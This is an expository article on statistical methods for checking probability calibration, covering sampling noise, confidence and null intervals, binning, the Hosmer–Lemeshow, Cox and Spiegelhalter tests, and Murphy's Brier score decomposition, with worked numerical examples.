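# Measuring calibration from yes-or-no outcomes: sampling noise, bias and confidence intervals

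## What a yes-or-no outcome reveals about a probability

Calibration is how closely a forecaster's probabilities match how often the forecast events happen. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days with a 30% forecast, about 80% of the days with an 80% forecast, and so on. Doctors also want calibration in models that predict disease, and machine-learning researchers look for it in classifiers and language models.

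Calibration is hard to check because we can't observe the probability of an event, only whether it happened. A forecast might give a 30% chance of rain tomorrow, but the outcome will be recorded as either 1 for rain or 0 for no rain. Over a finite number of forecasts, the frequency of ones almost never matches the forecast probabilities exactly, however good the forecasts are. To interpret a gap between forecast and frequency, we therefore need to work out how large a gap chance alone would produce.

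### The quantities involved

The *score*, written s, is the probability that a forecaster or model gives for an event. The *outcome*, written y, is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The mathematics is the same for any event that either happens or doesn't. For a classifier, the event is often "the model's answer is correct".

The *calibration curve*, c(s), is the true frequency of the event among all cases with score s in the population the forecaster might face. *Perfect calibration* means c(s) = s at every score the forecaster uses. If events with a score of 0.7 happen 60% of the time, then c(0.7) = 0.6 and the forecaster is overconfident at that score by 10 percentage points.

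The *true calibration error* is the average distance between c(s) and s over the population, E|c(s) − s|. Suppose half of a forecaster's scores are 0.7, with a true frequency of 0.6, and the other half are 0.3, with a true frequency of 0.3. The error is 0.05. Some authors average the squared distance instead, which here gives 0.005. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) calls the absolute version the expected calibration error, or ECE, but other papers use that name for an estimate computed from data. The true error depends on c(s), which nobody observes.

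The usual picture of calibration is the *reliability diagram*, a plot of observed frequency against score. Perfect calibration is the diagonal.

### One forecast, one outcome

If an event with a score of 0.7 happens, the difference y − s is +0.3, and if it doesn't, the difference is −0.7. Lane (2025), in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*, uses this example to show that a single case can have zero error only if its score is 0 or 1.

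Now suppose the score is right, so that such events happen 70% of the time. The average difference is then 0.7 × 0.3 − 0.3 × 0.7 = 0. The average squared difference, or variance, is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21, and the standard deviation is its square root, about 0.46. For any correct score s, the same algebra gives a variance of s(1 − s), which is the variance of a Bernoulli variable (one that can only be 0 or 1). It is largest, at 0.25, when the score is one half, and shrinks towards either end of the scale, reaching zero only at 0 and 1.

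If the score is wrong, the outcome minus the score no longer averages zero. With a score of 0.7 and a true frequency of 0.6, this difference averages −0.1. The variance of the outcome is 0.24, so the average squared difference is 0.24 + 0.01 = 0.25. The 10-point error in the score accounts for 4% of that and noise for the rest, but we can't separate the two in a single case.

Averaging over many cases helps separate sampling noise from error in the score. For n independent cases with the same score and a true outcome frequency of c, the observed frequency has variance c(1 − c)/n. This variance falls as n grows, while the error in the score does not change. The observed frequency is also an unbiased estimate of c, as *Calibrated and uncertain?* (2025) points out, meaning that it is right on average over all the datasets one might have collected.

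### What the noise is relative to

An outcome can be settled in advance and still produce noise with variance s(1 − s), so this variance does not measure how random the world is.

In *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts*, Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein (2022) give a toy example about rain. In one world, the probability of rain is 1/2 every day. In the other, God picked a random set of days before time began, and rain is certain on those days and impossible on the rest. No one could tell the two worlds apart from records of rainfall. They argue that no one can observe an individual probability, though one can measure the average outcome over a large enough group.

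Among cases that a perfectly calibrated forecaster scores at 0.7, the outcomes have a variance of 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, whatever facts the forecaster is missing. Suppose those facts guarantee the event in seven out of ten cases and rule it out in the other three. The forecaster is still perfectly calibrated, and the variance is still 0.21. Or suppose that, given the missing facts, half the cases have a probability of 0.5 and the other half 0.9. The average variance within the two halves is then 0.17, and the difference between the halves adds 0.04, which again makes 0.21. Taking more facts into account moves variance from within the groups to between them without changing the total.

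*On Individual Risk* (Dawid, 2014) compares two valid sets of forecasts, one with a fuller information base. When the less informed forecaster says 40%, the better informed one gives various probabilities that average 40% in the long run. With enough detail about the thumb, the coin and the air, even the probability of heads in a coin toss might go to 0 or 1 (quantum effects aside). The noise in a calibration check therefore depends on the score, and so on what the forecaster knew.

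Calibration alone doesn't measure how much a forecaster knows. In a climate where it rains on half of all days, a forecaster who always says 50% is calibrated, and so is one who always says 0 or 100% and is always right. Dawid uses this example to show that calibration is a weak requirement. The two forecasters also differ in noise, because the variance of each outcome given the forecast is as large as possible for the first and zero for the second.

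### Which things are random

A standard deviation describes what would vary if someone repeated the exercise, so it depends on what they would repeat. *Noisy-Label Calibration* treats each case, with its score and outcome, as a fresh draw from a population. *Honest calibration assessment for binary outcome predictions* (Dimitriadis, Dümbgen and colleagues, 2022) holds the scores fixed and lets only the outcomes vary, where an outcome at score s is 1 with probability c(s). For perfectly calibrated forecasts, both approaches give the variance s(1 − s) at a given score s.

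The number of successes can vary less when a test repeats the same questions, with all the facts that bear on each answer unchanged, than when it draws new ones. Suppose 100 questions have a score of 0.8. If the model always answers the same way and the correct answers never change, the number of successes over repeated runs has a standard deviation of zero. If fifty of the questions have a 70% chance of success and fifty have a 90% chance, the standard deviation is about 3.9. In both situations, drawing 100 new questions from the population each time would give a standard deviation of 4.0.

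Evaluations of language models show this split because a model can answer the same question more than once. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as a random draw from an unseen "super-population" and divides the variance of the average score into a part from the choice of questions and a part from the model's varying answers. In Miller's example, the chance of a right answer is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions. The choice of questions then contributes 1/12 to the variance of a single question's score, and the varying answers contribute 1/6. Asking each question many times can remove the second part, which is two-thirds of the total, but not the first. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) calls the two parts data noise and prediction noise, and adds that data noise cannot be measured directly on a fixed list of questions.

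The statement "this model was overconfident by 4 points on these 100 questions" can be a fact about those questions, with no sampling error. People nearly always want to know whether the model is overconfident on questions it hasn't been asked yet. Using these 100 questions to estimate that introduces sampling error, because a different 100 could have given a different result.

### A hundred forecasts at 80%

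The simplest numerical example is 100 independent events, each with a forecast of 80%. *Plots of the cumulative differences between observed and expected values* (Tygert, 2020) and *Metrics of calibration for probabilistic predictions* (Arrieta-Ibarra, Gujral and colleagues, 2022) both start with it.

Suppose a forecaster gives 100 events a score of 0.8 each. Most methods for judging a calibration error start from the *null hypothesis of perfect calibration*, the assumption that each outcome is 1 with probability exactly equal to its score. Under this hypothesis, the expected number of successes is 80. If the outcomes are independent, their variances add, so the count has variance 100 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 16 and standard deviation 4. A perfectly calibrated forecaster will see exactly 80 successes only about 10% of the time. The count will be within two standard deviations of 80, between 72 and 88,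 about 97% of the time.

That range is a *null interval*, the range in which a result falls with a set probability if the forecasts are perfectly calibrated. Seventy-five successes is unremarkable, but 70 is harder to attribute to chance, because the probability of a count at least 10 away from 80 is about 0.02. This is the *p-value*, the probability under the null hypothesis of a result at least as extreme as the observed one.

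The spread of the count depends heavily on whether the events are independent. Suppose the 100 events come in 20 groups of five, and the events in a group always happen or fail together, as rain might at five neighbouring stations. The standard deviation of the count then rises from 4 to about 9, so 70 successes would not be unusual. Real tests have this problem. On DROP, a reading test with several questions per passage, Miller found that allowing for the grouping raised the standard error of a model's average result from 0.44 to 1.34.

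The same variance determines how many cases are needed to estimate a frequency to a given precision. Under the normal approximation, an estimate falls within E of the true frequency p 95% of the time if the number of cases is p(1 − p)(1.96/E)². MacEwan University's *10.4 Margin of Error and Sample Size Calculation for Proportion* derives the formula. The last column below shows the number of cases needed for a margin of 2 percentage points.

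| True frequency | Variance of one outcome | Standard deviation of the frequency in 100 cases | Cases needed for ±2 points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 0.25 | 5.0 points | 2,401 |
| 70% | 0.21 | 4.6 points | 2,017 |
| 80% | 0.16 | 4.0 points | 1,537 |
| 90% | 0.09 | 3.0 points | 865 |
| 95% | 0.0475 | 2.2 points | 457 |

Halving the margin of error takes four times as many cases, so getting within 1 percentage point near 50% requires about 9,600 cases for a single score.

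### Null intervals and confidence intervals

Suppose 74 of the 100 events happen. The null interval of 72 to 88 contains 74, so the result is compatible with perfect calibration.

A *confidence interval* is a range computed from the data by a method that captures the true value with a set probability, whatever that value is. With 74 successes, the usual formula for a 95% interval gives 0.74 ± 1.96 × √(0.74 × 0.26/100), or roughly 65% to 83%. The range includes 80%, so, like the null interval, it is consistent with perfect calibration. But it also includes 66%, which would mean that the forecaster is overconfident by 14 points. The null interval doesn't show this possibility because it covers only the results expected from a perfect forecaster, without identifying which imperfect forecasters could get the same results.

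When there are few cases, a result inside a null interval is weak evidence of good calibration. If the true frequency were 74%, the number of yes outcomes in a batch of 100 would fall outside 72 to 88 only about 28% of the time. That percentage is the *power* of the check, its probability of detecting a miscalibration of a given size.

The two intervals are closely related, though. One way to build a confidence interval is to test every possible true frequency and keep those that would not make the observed count surprising. The classical Clopper–Pearson bounds, on which Dimitriadis and colleagues base their 2022 method, work like this. The simpler formula used above is an approximation and can disagree with the null interval near the edges. For example, 87 successes is inside the null interval, but the formula gives 80.4% to 93.6%, which excludes 80%. The Clopper–Pearson interval is wider,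 about 79% to 93%, and includes 80%.

On a reliability diagram, null intervals are drawn around the diagonal and confidence intervals around the estimated curve. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2020), in *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*, call the null intervals "consistency bands". These show how far the plotted curve would stray from the diagonal if the forecasts were calibrated, while the confidence bands show where the true curve might be. Consistency bands extend the consistency bars that Bröcker and Smith (2006) computed by resampling in *Increasing the Reliability of Reliability Diagrams*. The two kinds of band are easy to confuse because both are shaded strips with "90%" or "95%" in the caption, and a reader who confuses them will misread the plot.

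The 95% in a confidence interval means that, over many repetitions of the method, about 95% of the intervals contain the true value. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, a systematic review of empirical studies, reports that a high proportion of respondents overstate the certainty that a particular interval contains the true value. Tygert notes that in a diagram with 100 groups of cases and a 95% interval for each, around five intervals will miss the true value by chance.

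### When scores never repeat

The discussion so far has assumed 100 cases with the same score. A forecaster who only ever says 0%, 10%, 20% and so on up to 100% will eventually produce that many. Most statistical and machine-learning models won't, because their scores can take any value between 0 and 1, and typically no two are equal. A model might give one patient 0.8137 and the next 0.8141, with a single outcome for each. Each point on the calibration curve therefore has at most one observed outcome, and usually none.

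A single outcome tells us almost nothing about a frequency, so we have to combine information from cases with similar scores. The standard method is to divide the scale from 0 to 1 into intervals, or bins, and treat all the cases in a bin as though they shared a score. Each bin's mean score and mean outcome give one point on the reliability diagram. The *binned calibration error* is the average gap between these two means, weighted by each bin's share of the cases. It is the usual estimate of the true calibration error.

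The remaining noise depends on how many cases are in each bin. Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, ran a simulation with a model that predicts whether adults in hospital with covid-19 will deteriorate. They drew 100 samples of 100 patients each, generated outcomes as if the model's probabilities were exactly right, and fitted a calibration curve to each sample. Any departure from the diagonal was therefore noise. The curves showed observed frequencies from about 0.6 to 1 for patients with a score of 0.9, and from about 0 to 0.3 for those with scores below 0.05. A hundred patients who all had a score of 0.9 would have given a frequency mostly between 0.84 and 0.96. The range was wider in the simulation because the patients were spread over the whole scale, and only a few had scores near 0.9.

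Wider bins hold more cases, which reduces sampling noise, but they can also hide miscalibration when errors in opposite directions cancel. Suppose a bin contains 50 cases with a score of 0.65 and a true frequency of 0.75, and 50 with a score of 0.75 and a true frequency of 0.65. Every score is off by 0.10, but the mean score and the expected frequency are both 0.70, so the bin shows no error apart from noise. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* mentions this kind of concealment and sampling error as the two ways binning can go wrong.

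Narrower bins hide less miscalibration, but each holds fewer cases, so the estimate is noisier. With one case per bin, the bins hide nothing, but the result has almost nothing to do with calibration. A perfectly calibrated forecaster with scores near 0.7 would show an average gap of 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42. Even at sensible widths, the estimate for perfectly calibrated forecasts is above zero on average, because chance gaps in either direction count as positive. A metric's average value under perfect calibration is its *noise floor*.

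Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues regard the trade-off between noise and resolution as unavoidable for any binned measure, and object that an analyst can choose bins that give the desired result. The choice of bins matters a great deal in small samples. In a 2020 paper, Dimitriadis and colleagues drew reliability diagrams for one set of rain forecasts for Niamey, Niger, from a season with 86 forecast days. The diagrams with 9, 10 and 11 equal bins looked drastically different.

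The alternative to fixed bins is to assume something about the curve's shape, for instance that the true frequency never falls as the score rises, or that it changes smoothly. Some such assumption is hard to avoid. *T-Cal* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2023) proves that for continuously varying scores, no test can reliably detect miscalibration if the curve may be any continuous function. This is because a curve that wiggles fast enough around the diagonal produces outcomes that look like those of a perfectly calibrated forecaster.

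## Significance tests of forecasts, 1958 to 1993

In 1958 the statistician David Cox avoided grouping cases by assuming a shape for the calibration curve that has only two unknown numbers. His short paper *Two further applications of a model for binary regression* works with log-odds, logit(s) = ln(s/(1 − s)). On this scale 50% is 0, 90% is about 2.2 and 10% is about −2.2. Cox assumed that the curve is a straight line there:

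logit c(s) = a + b × logit(s)

Perfect calibration means an intercept a of 0 and a slope b of 1. If b is 1 and a is positive, then at every score events happen more often than the forecaster says. If b is below 1, the scores are too extreme. With a = 0 and b = 0.67, for example, events with a score of 90% happen about 81% of the time, and events with a score of 10% happen about 19% of the time.

Cox proposed a score test of a = 0 and b = 1, as Lee and colleagues recount. ("Score" here means the slope of the likelihood, not the forecaster's score.) The test needs only two sums over the cases, Σ(y − s) and Σ(y − s) × logit(s), and no estimates of a and b. Both sums average zero if the forecasts are perfectly calibrated. Squaring them and dividing by their variances, with an allowance for any correlation between them, gives a statistic that in large samples follows a *chi-squared distribution*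 with two degrees of freedom. This is the distribution of the sum of two independent squared standard normal variables, which exceeds 5.99 only 5% of the time. Many analysts now estimate a and b and use a likelihood-ratio test, whose statistic has the same distribution in large samples.

If the miscalibration is a straight line in log-odds, no test does better. For this reason, *Model-Based ROC Curve*, a simulation study of a newer calibration test, uses the likelihood-ratio test as its gold standard in that setting. But a calibration curve that crosses the diagonal several times can leave both of Cox's sums near zero. In 2014, Nattino, Finazzi and Bertolini addressed this by adding squared, cubed and higher powers of logit(s) until another term no longer improved the fit. Lemeshow (2018), in *Assessing Calibration of Logistic Regression Models*, applied their method to a model that predicts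 death among 200 intensive-care patients. The method kept the squared term, but the cubed term barely improved the fit. After allowing for the search over powers, the test of perfect calibration gave p = 0.30.

### Chi-squared tests on groups

In 1962 Miller (an earlier author than the Miller of *Adding Error Bars to Evals*) suggested a chi-squared test for several series of events, each with its own probability. This needs no assumption about the curve, but it does need repeated scores. Suppose a forecaster uses K different scores, and O of the n cases with score s turn out to be events. The statistic adds up, over the K scores,

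(O − ns)² / (ns(1 − s))

Each term is the squared distance between the observed and expected counts, measured in standard deviations. For 74 successes in 100 events forecast at 80%, the term is 6²/16 = 2.25. Under perfect calibration, each term averages 1, and the total approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with K degrees of freedom. *Auto-Calibration Tests for Discrete Finite Regression Functions* (Wüthrich, 2024) derives the same result for outcomes of any kind, provided the test data are independent of the data used to build the forecasts.

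Squaring removes the direction of each gap. Suppose there are ten groups of equal variance, and the count in each is exactly one standard deviation too low. The statistic is 10, which is its average value for a perfect forecaster, and p = 0.44. Yet the total count is 3.2 standard deviations too low, and a gap that large would happen by chance only about once in 600 tries.

Hosmer and Lemeshow (1980) adapted the idea to logistic regression, where scores rarely repeat. They sorted the cases by score, cut them into ten groups of about equal size, and compared the observed number of events O in each group with the expected number E, the sum of the group's scores. With n cases in a group, its term is

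(O − E)² / (E(1 − E/n))

The Hosmer–Lemeshow statistic adds (O − E)²/E for the events to the corresponding quantity for the non-events, where O and E are the observed and expected counts in a group. *A Confidence Interval for the ℓ2 Expected Calibration Error* (Sun, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026) notes that this is close to the squared form of binned calibration error, which divides by the group size instead of the expected counts. Dividing by the expected counts gives more weight to a gap of a given size when the forecast probability is near 0 or 1, where there is less noise.

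Lemeshow's table for the 200 intensive-care patients gives a statistic of 4.00. Over half of it comes from two groups in which the model expected one death each, but two patients died in one and none in the other. The chi-squared distribution is a poor approximation when expected counts are that small. Merging groups raises the counts but lowers the power, and Lemeshow warns that with fewer than six groups the test will almost always indicate a good fit.

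### Degrees of freedom

The p-value also depends on whether the analyst fitted the model to the same cases used in the test. If so, Hosmer and Lemeshow's rule is to subtract two from the number of groups to get the degrees of freedom, so ten groups give eight.

This is because fitting removes some of the noise. Maximum-likelihood logistic regression with an intercept makes the expected number of events exactly equal the observed number, so the observed and expected deaths in Lemeshow's table both add up to 40. It also makes Σ(y − s) × logit(s) exactly zero. Cox's test uses only these two sums, Σ(y − s) and Σ(y − s) × logit(s), so it can never reject a logistic regression on the data used to fit it. The Hosmer–Lemeshow test still can, but the gaps it measures are smaller than chance would produce if the scores had been fixed in advance. Subtracting exactly two degrees of freedom is an approximation,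 which Hosmer and Lemeshow supported with simulations.

On new data, the predicted and observed totals need not agree, so ten groups give ten degrees of freedom rather than eight. A statistic of 17 is significant at the 5% level with eight degrees of freedom (p = 0.03) but not with ten (p = 0.07).

Subtracting two from the number of groups to get the degrees of freedom is not always enough. In *Improving the Hosmer-Lemeshow Goodness-of-Fit Test in Large Models with Replicated Trials*, Surjanovic and Loughin (2021) simulated data in which several cases share the same predictor values. At a fixed sample size, both the rate of false rejections and the power fell as the model grew more complex.

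The test's result also depends on the number of groups. Lemeshow ran the test on 4,212 new patients with 10 to 150 groups, in steps of 10. Fourteen of the fifteen p-values were above 0.05, but 50 groups gave 0.02, so an analyst who tried only 50 groups would have rejected the model. The p-values were 0.41 with 40 groups and 0.17 with 60.

### Spiegelhalter's test

Spiegelhalter (1986), in *Probabilistic prediction in patient management and clinical trials*, found a test that needs neither groups nor a fitted curve. It starts from the Brier score, the average of (y − s)² over all cases. Because y can only be 0 or 1,

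(y − s)² = s(1 − s) + (y − s)(1 − 2s)

To check this, put y = 1, which makes both sides (1 − s)², and then y = 0, which makes both sides s². The term s(1 − s) depends only on the score, and it is the squared error that a calibrated forecaster should expect. The other term averages zero under perfect calibration, with variance (1 − 2s)² s(1 − s). Adding up over independent cases and dividing by the standard deviation gives

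z = Σ(y − s)(1 − 2s) / √(Σ(1 − 2s)² s(1 − s))

In large samples z is approximately standard normal under perfect calibration, so a value beyond ±1.96 is significant at the 5% level. A positive z means the squared error is larger than the scores imply. If 100 events are each given a score of 80% and 74 of them occur, z = (−6 × −0.6)/2.4 = 1.5.

A forecast of exactly 0.5 adds nothing to the numerator or denominator of z, because its squared error is 0.25 whether or not the event happens. Adding a thousand 50% forecasts would leave z unchanged, even if all thousand events happened.

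Errors at different scores can also cancel. Suppose half the scores are 0.2, with a true frequency of 0.3, and the other half are 0.8, with a true frequency of 0.9. On average, each case scored 0.2 adds 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06 to the numerator of z, and each case scored 0.8 adds 0.1 × (−0.6) = −0.06. Every score is 10 percentage points too low, but z averages zero regardless of the number of cases. *Weighted Brier Score* (2024) says the test assesses calibration only in a global sense, and proposes weighting the cases differently. It also warns against treating the Brier score as a measure of calibration, since the score includes the s(1 − s) term.

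### One set of scores, three sets of outcomes

Suppose a forecaster gives 200 independent events the scores 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95, with 20 events at each score. The table shows three possible sets of outcomes.

| Score | Expected events | Scores too extreme | Scores too low | Alternating gaps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.05 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.15 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| 0.25 | 5 | 7 | 7 | 2 |
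| 0.35 | 7 | 9 | 9 | 10 |
| 0.45 | 9 | 11 | 11 | 6 |
| 0.55 | 11 | 9 | 13 | 8 |
| 0.65 | 13 | 11 | 15 | 16 |
| 0.75 | 15 | 13 | 17 | 12 |
| 0.85 | 17 | 15 | 19 | 20 |
| 0.95 | 19 | 18 | 20 | 19 |

In the column where the scores are too extreme, two events occurred at a score of 0.05, and the forecaster expected one. The variance is 20 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.95, so this group adds 1²/0.95 = 1.05 to the Hosmer–Lemeshow statistic and 1 × 0.9 = 0.9 to the numerator of Spiegelhalter's z. Over all ten groups, the Hosmer–Lemeshow statistic is 10.8. Spiegelhalter's numerator is 8.2 and its standard deviation is 2.61, which gives z = 3.14. The Brier score is 0.2085, compared with an expected 0.1675 if these scores were calibrated.

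| Test | Scores too extreme | Scores too low | Alternating gaps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hosmer–Lemeshow, 10 degrees of freedom | 10.8 (p = 0.38) | 10.8 (p = 0.38) | 19.5 (p = 0.03) |
| Spiegelhalter's z | 3.14 (p = 0.002) | 0 (p = 1) | 0 (p = 1) |
| Cox's score test, 2 degrees of freedom | 9.4 (p = 0.009) | 9.7 (p = 0.008) | 0 (p = 1) |

The Hosmer–Lemeshow statistic is identical in the first two columns because the gaps differ only in sign. It is the only one of the three tests that detects the alternating gaps, which cancel out in the other two.

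It makes little sense to rank these tests without saying what kind of error one expects. Lane reports an experiment in which researchers deliberately made a calibrated classifier miscalibrated. Spiegelhalter's test gave less significant p-values than the Hosmer–Lemeshow test, and Lane suggests that Spiegelhalter's test is less powerful. That may be right for the distortion used in the experiment, but Spiegelhalter's test is more powerful when a forecaster's scores are simply too extreme.

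### Forecasts made in sequence

The denominators in these tests add up the variances of separate cases, which is correct only if the gaps y − s are uncorrelated. Forecasters usually learn from past outcomes, so today's score depends on yesterday's outcome. In *Evaluating Probability Forecasts*, Lai, Gross and Shen (2011) criticise Spiegelhalter's test for implicitly assuming that the forecasts are independent.

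Seillier-Moiseiwitsch and Dawid showed in 1993 that the normal approximation can still hold under this kind of dependence. Suppose a forecaster gives the first of two events a probability of 50%. If it happens, the forecaster gives the second event 80%, and if it doesn't, 20%. If these probabilities are right, the two outcomes agree 80% of the time, so they are strongly correlated. But the second gap, meaning the outcome minus its forecast probability, averages zero whatever happened first. The two gaps are therefore uncorrelated, and the variance of their sum is the sum of their variances, 0.25 + 0.16 = 0.41.

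The same argument works for a sequence of any length. The running total of the gaps is a *martingale*, a quantity whose expected next value, given everything known so far, is its current value. A gambler's winnings in a fair game are another example. A central limit theorem for martingales then says that, under some regularity conditions, the ratio

Σw(y − s) / √(Σw² s(1 − s))

approaches a standard normal distribution as the number of forecasts grows. Here w is a weight for each forecast, which can be anything that depends only on information available before the outcome. With w = 1 this is a test of the total count, and with w = 1 − 2s it is Spiegelhalter's test. Setting w to 1 for scores between 0.7 and 0.8 and to 0 elsewhere tests a single bin. In *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, published in 1982, Dawid had already used 0-or-1 weights of this kind to prove that a forecaster whose beliefs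 obey the laws of probability must expect to be well calibrated in the long run.

The ratio uses only the scores the forecaster gave and the outcomes that followed. It therefore satisfies what Dawid, in *Fundamentals of Prequential Analysis*, calls the weak prequential principle, under which an assessment should not depend on what the forecaster would have said after a different history.

Seillier-Moiseiwitsch and Dawid also used a rival's forecasts to set the weights. The forecaster who always says 50% in a climate where it rains on half of all days is perfectly calibrated, because c(0.5) = 0.5. Suppose that a rival with the same information correctly says 70% on some days and 30% on the others. If the weight is the difference between the two forecasts, the numerator grows by 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 a day on average, and the test eventually rejects the first forecaster. The 1993 null hypothesis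 is stricter than c(s) = s, because it requires each score to be the right probability given everything the forecaster knew.

The result doesn't cover every kind of dependence. A forecaster who gives probabilities for five neighbouring weather stations on the same evening doesn't know whether it rained at one when forecasting the next. The five gaps can then be strongly correlated, which makes the standard deviation too small, as it was for the grouped events in the earlier example of 100 forecasts. The approximation also requires enough noise. If the scores move quickly to 0 or 1 and stay there, the sum in the denominator stops growing and the ratio need not approach a normal distribution.

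### Too few cases and too many

Researchers have two long-standing complaints about these tests: that they miss serious errors in small samples, and that they reject nearly perfect models in large ones. Both follow from how the statistics grow. With g groups and scores fixed in advance, the Hosmer–Lemeshow statistic averages g under perfect calibration. A small miscalibration raises that average by roughly the sum over the groups of

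n(c − s)² / (s(1 − s))

which statisticians call the *noncentrality*. It is proportional to the number of cases. Suppose a model's scores are all near 50% and the true frequencies are 2.5 points higher. With ten groups and 200 cases, the noncentrality is 0.5 and the test rejects about 6% of the time, hardly more than the 5% for a perfect model. With 2,000 cases it rejects about 27% of the time, and with 20,000 almost always. The model's error is the same each time.

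With a small sample, a high p-value is thus weak evidence of calibration, as is a result inside a null interval. Medical papers still often report a high Hosmer–Lemeshow p-value as a sign of good fit.

*A Cross‐Nationally Validated Nomogram for Cardiometabolic Multimorbidity in Overweight/Obese Older Adults* is more careful. In an external group of patients, the Hosmer–Lemeshow test gave a statistic of 6.6 and p = 0.58, although 1.51 times as many events occurred as the model predicted and Cox's slope was 0.67. The paper attributes the high p-value to the test's limited power against systematic errors. That explanation requires a very small number of events, because the statistic can't be less than the squared difference between the observed and expected total events, divided by the variance of the total. With a 51% excess, a statistic of 6.6 implies at most about 25 expected events. If more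 were expected, the statistic and the ratio can't both describe the same predictions.

One response to low power is to use a better test. Ebrahim's thesis *Goodness-of-Fit Tests and Calibration Machine-Learning Algorithms* (2026) compared about 30 tests in simulations. Those with both high power and the correct rate of false alarms included the Italian calibration test, which extends Cox's regression, and several that standardise or smooth the gaps between forecasts and outcomes. The abstract's list of the best performers includes neither Hosmer–Lemeshow nor Spiegelhalter. Ebrahim advises against relying on formal tests alone and recommends using several alongside a calibration plot.

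The best-known figures on large samples come from *Assessing the calibration of mortality benchmarks in critical care* (2007), in which Kramer and Zimmerman simulated intensive-care patients whose risk of death depended on 23 variables. They generated 1,000 datasets at each of three sizes. When the predictions were exactly right, the number of patients did not affect the results of the Hosmer–Lemeshow test. When observed mortality differed from predicted mortality by 0.4%, the test rejected 10% of the models with 5,000 patients, 34% with 10,000 and all of them with 50,000.

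*External validation of prognostic models for critically ill patients* (2007) found the same sensitivity in real data, using 41,239 Dutch admissions and smaller samples drawn from them. It recommends dropping calibration significance tests in this setting and adjusting the models to fit local patients.

A large sample can make it too easy to dismiss evidence of poor calibration, though. *Medical emergency teams are associated with reduced mortality* used a dataset of 5.9 million people, and the Hosmer–Lemeshow test suggested poor calibration. The paper cites Kramer and Zimmerman on why this often happens with large samples. But the problem was real, since the paper also reports that the model substantially overestimated deaths among people with a predicted risk below 0.5%. Only 1.25% of people in the dataset died, so errors in very low predicted risks could affect a large share of the dataset.

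Lemeshow and various co-authors have tried several ways to keep the test usable in large samples. Paul, Pennell and Lemeshow proposed in 2013 to increase the number of groups with the sample size, using

g = 2 + 8(n/1000)²

This formula gives 10 groups for 1,000 cases, 34 for 2,000 and 130 for 4,000. The extra groups add noise to the statistic, whose standard deviation under perfect calibration is about √(2g). With g set by the formula, this standard deviation and the noncentrality both grow in proportion to n, so the power stays roughly constant. The formula caps the number of groups at half the number of events or non-events, whichever is smaller, and it breaks down above 25,000 cases. Yu, Xu and Zhu (2017), in *A modified Hosmer–Lemeshow test for large data sets*, found in simulations that the formula also performs poorly for some models.

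Bartley and colleagues, including Lemeshow, tested many small samples from a large dataset. For 100,000 cases or more, they recommend drawing 100 subsets of 5,000 and rejecting the model if more than 10 give a significant result. Below 100,000 cases, this procedure rejected correct models too often. Both methods limit the power by design, and the size of the errors they miss depends on the somewhat arbitrary choice of a reference sample size.

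Nattino, Pennell and Lemeshow (2020), in *Assessing the goodness of fit of logistic regression models in large samples*, rescale the noncentrality so that it measures how badly the model fits, regardless of the number of cases. They then give a confidence interval for this measure and test the null hypothesis that the fit is acceptable for practical purposes, even if imperfect. Their example is a model of infant deaths after the first month of life, with more than 300,000 observations. Lai and colleagues had argued in 2011 that perfect prediction is an unrealistic benchmark, and that rejecting it in a large sample shows little about how good the forecasts are. They proposed confidence intervals for a forecaster's average loss, such as the mean squared distance between the forecasts and the true probabilities.

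## Error bars and bias corrections in weather forecasting, 1973 to 2014

A significance test can reject perfect calibration without measuring how far off the forecasts are. Meteorologists already had a way that seemed to measure this. They often grade forecasts by the Brier score, the average of (y − s)², which Allan Murphy split in 1973 into reliability, resolution and uncertainty. The reliability term is a squared calibration error.

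### Murphy's three terms

Sort the forecasts into groups that share a score. In a group with score s where a fraction f of the events happened, the average squared error is

f(1 − s)² + (1 − f)s² = (f − s)² + f(1 − f)

The first part, (f − s)², is the squared gap between the point and the diagonal on a reliability diagram. The second part, averaged over the groups, equals F(1 − F) minus the variance of f between groups, where F is the overall frequency of events. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) gives the algebra line by line. With n forecasts in total and m in each group, the three terms are

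reliability = Σ(m/n)(f − s)²

resolution = Σ(m/n)(f − F)²

uncertainty = F(1 − F)

and the Brier score is reliability − resolution + uncertainty. Despite the name, a low reliability term is good.

Siegert's *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* describes the first two terms as differences between Brier scores. Reliability is how much the score would have improved if the forecaster had said f instead of s in every group. Resolution is how much better those recalibrated forecasts score than saying F every time.

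The forecaster whose scores looked too extreme gave 200 events scores of 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95, with 20 events at each score. The Brier score is the reliability term minus the resolution plus the uncertainty, or 0.0085 − 0.05 + 0.25 = 0.2085. Nearly all of the 0.0085 improvement that recalibration appears to offer could be noise.

### The noise in a squared gap

Let c be the true frequency in a group. The gap f − s is the sum of the forecaster's error, c − s, and a chance error, f − c, which averages zero and has variance c(1 − c)/m. The squared gap therefore averages

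(c − s)² + c(1 − c)/m

In the reliability term this group has weight m/n, so the m cancels in the noise part. The expected reliability term is

Σ(m/n)(c − s)² + (1/n)Σ c(1 − c)

where both sums run over the groups. For perfect forecasts the first sum is zero, which leaves a noise floor of (1/n)Σ s(1 − s).

With 10 groups, 500 forecasts and s(1 − s) averaging about 0.2, the floor is 10 × 0.2/500 = 0.004. Its square root is 0.063, so a perfect forecaster would seem to be off by about 6 percentage points. A forecaster whose scores were all really off by 5 points would average about 0.0025 + 0.004 = 0.0065, and most of that would be noise. For the 200 forecasts above, the floor is 0.0084, almost the same as the observed 0.0085.

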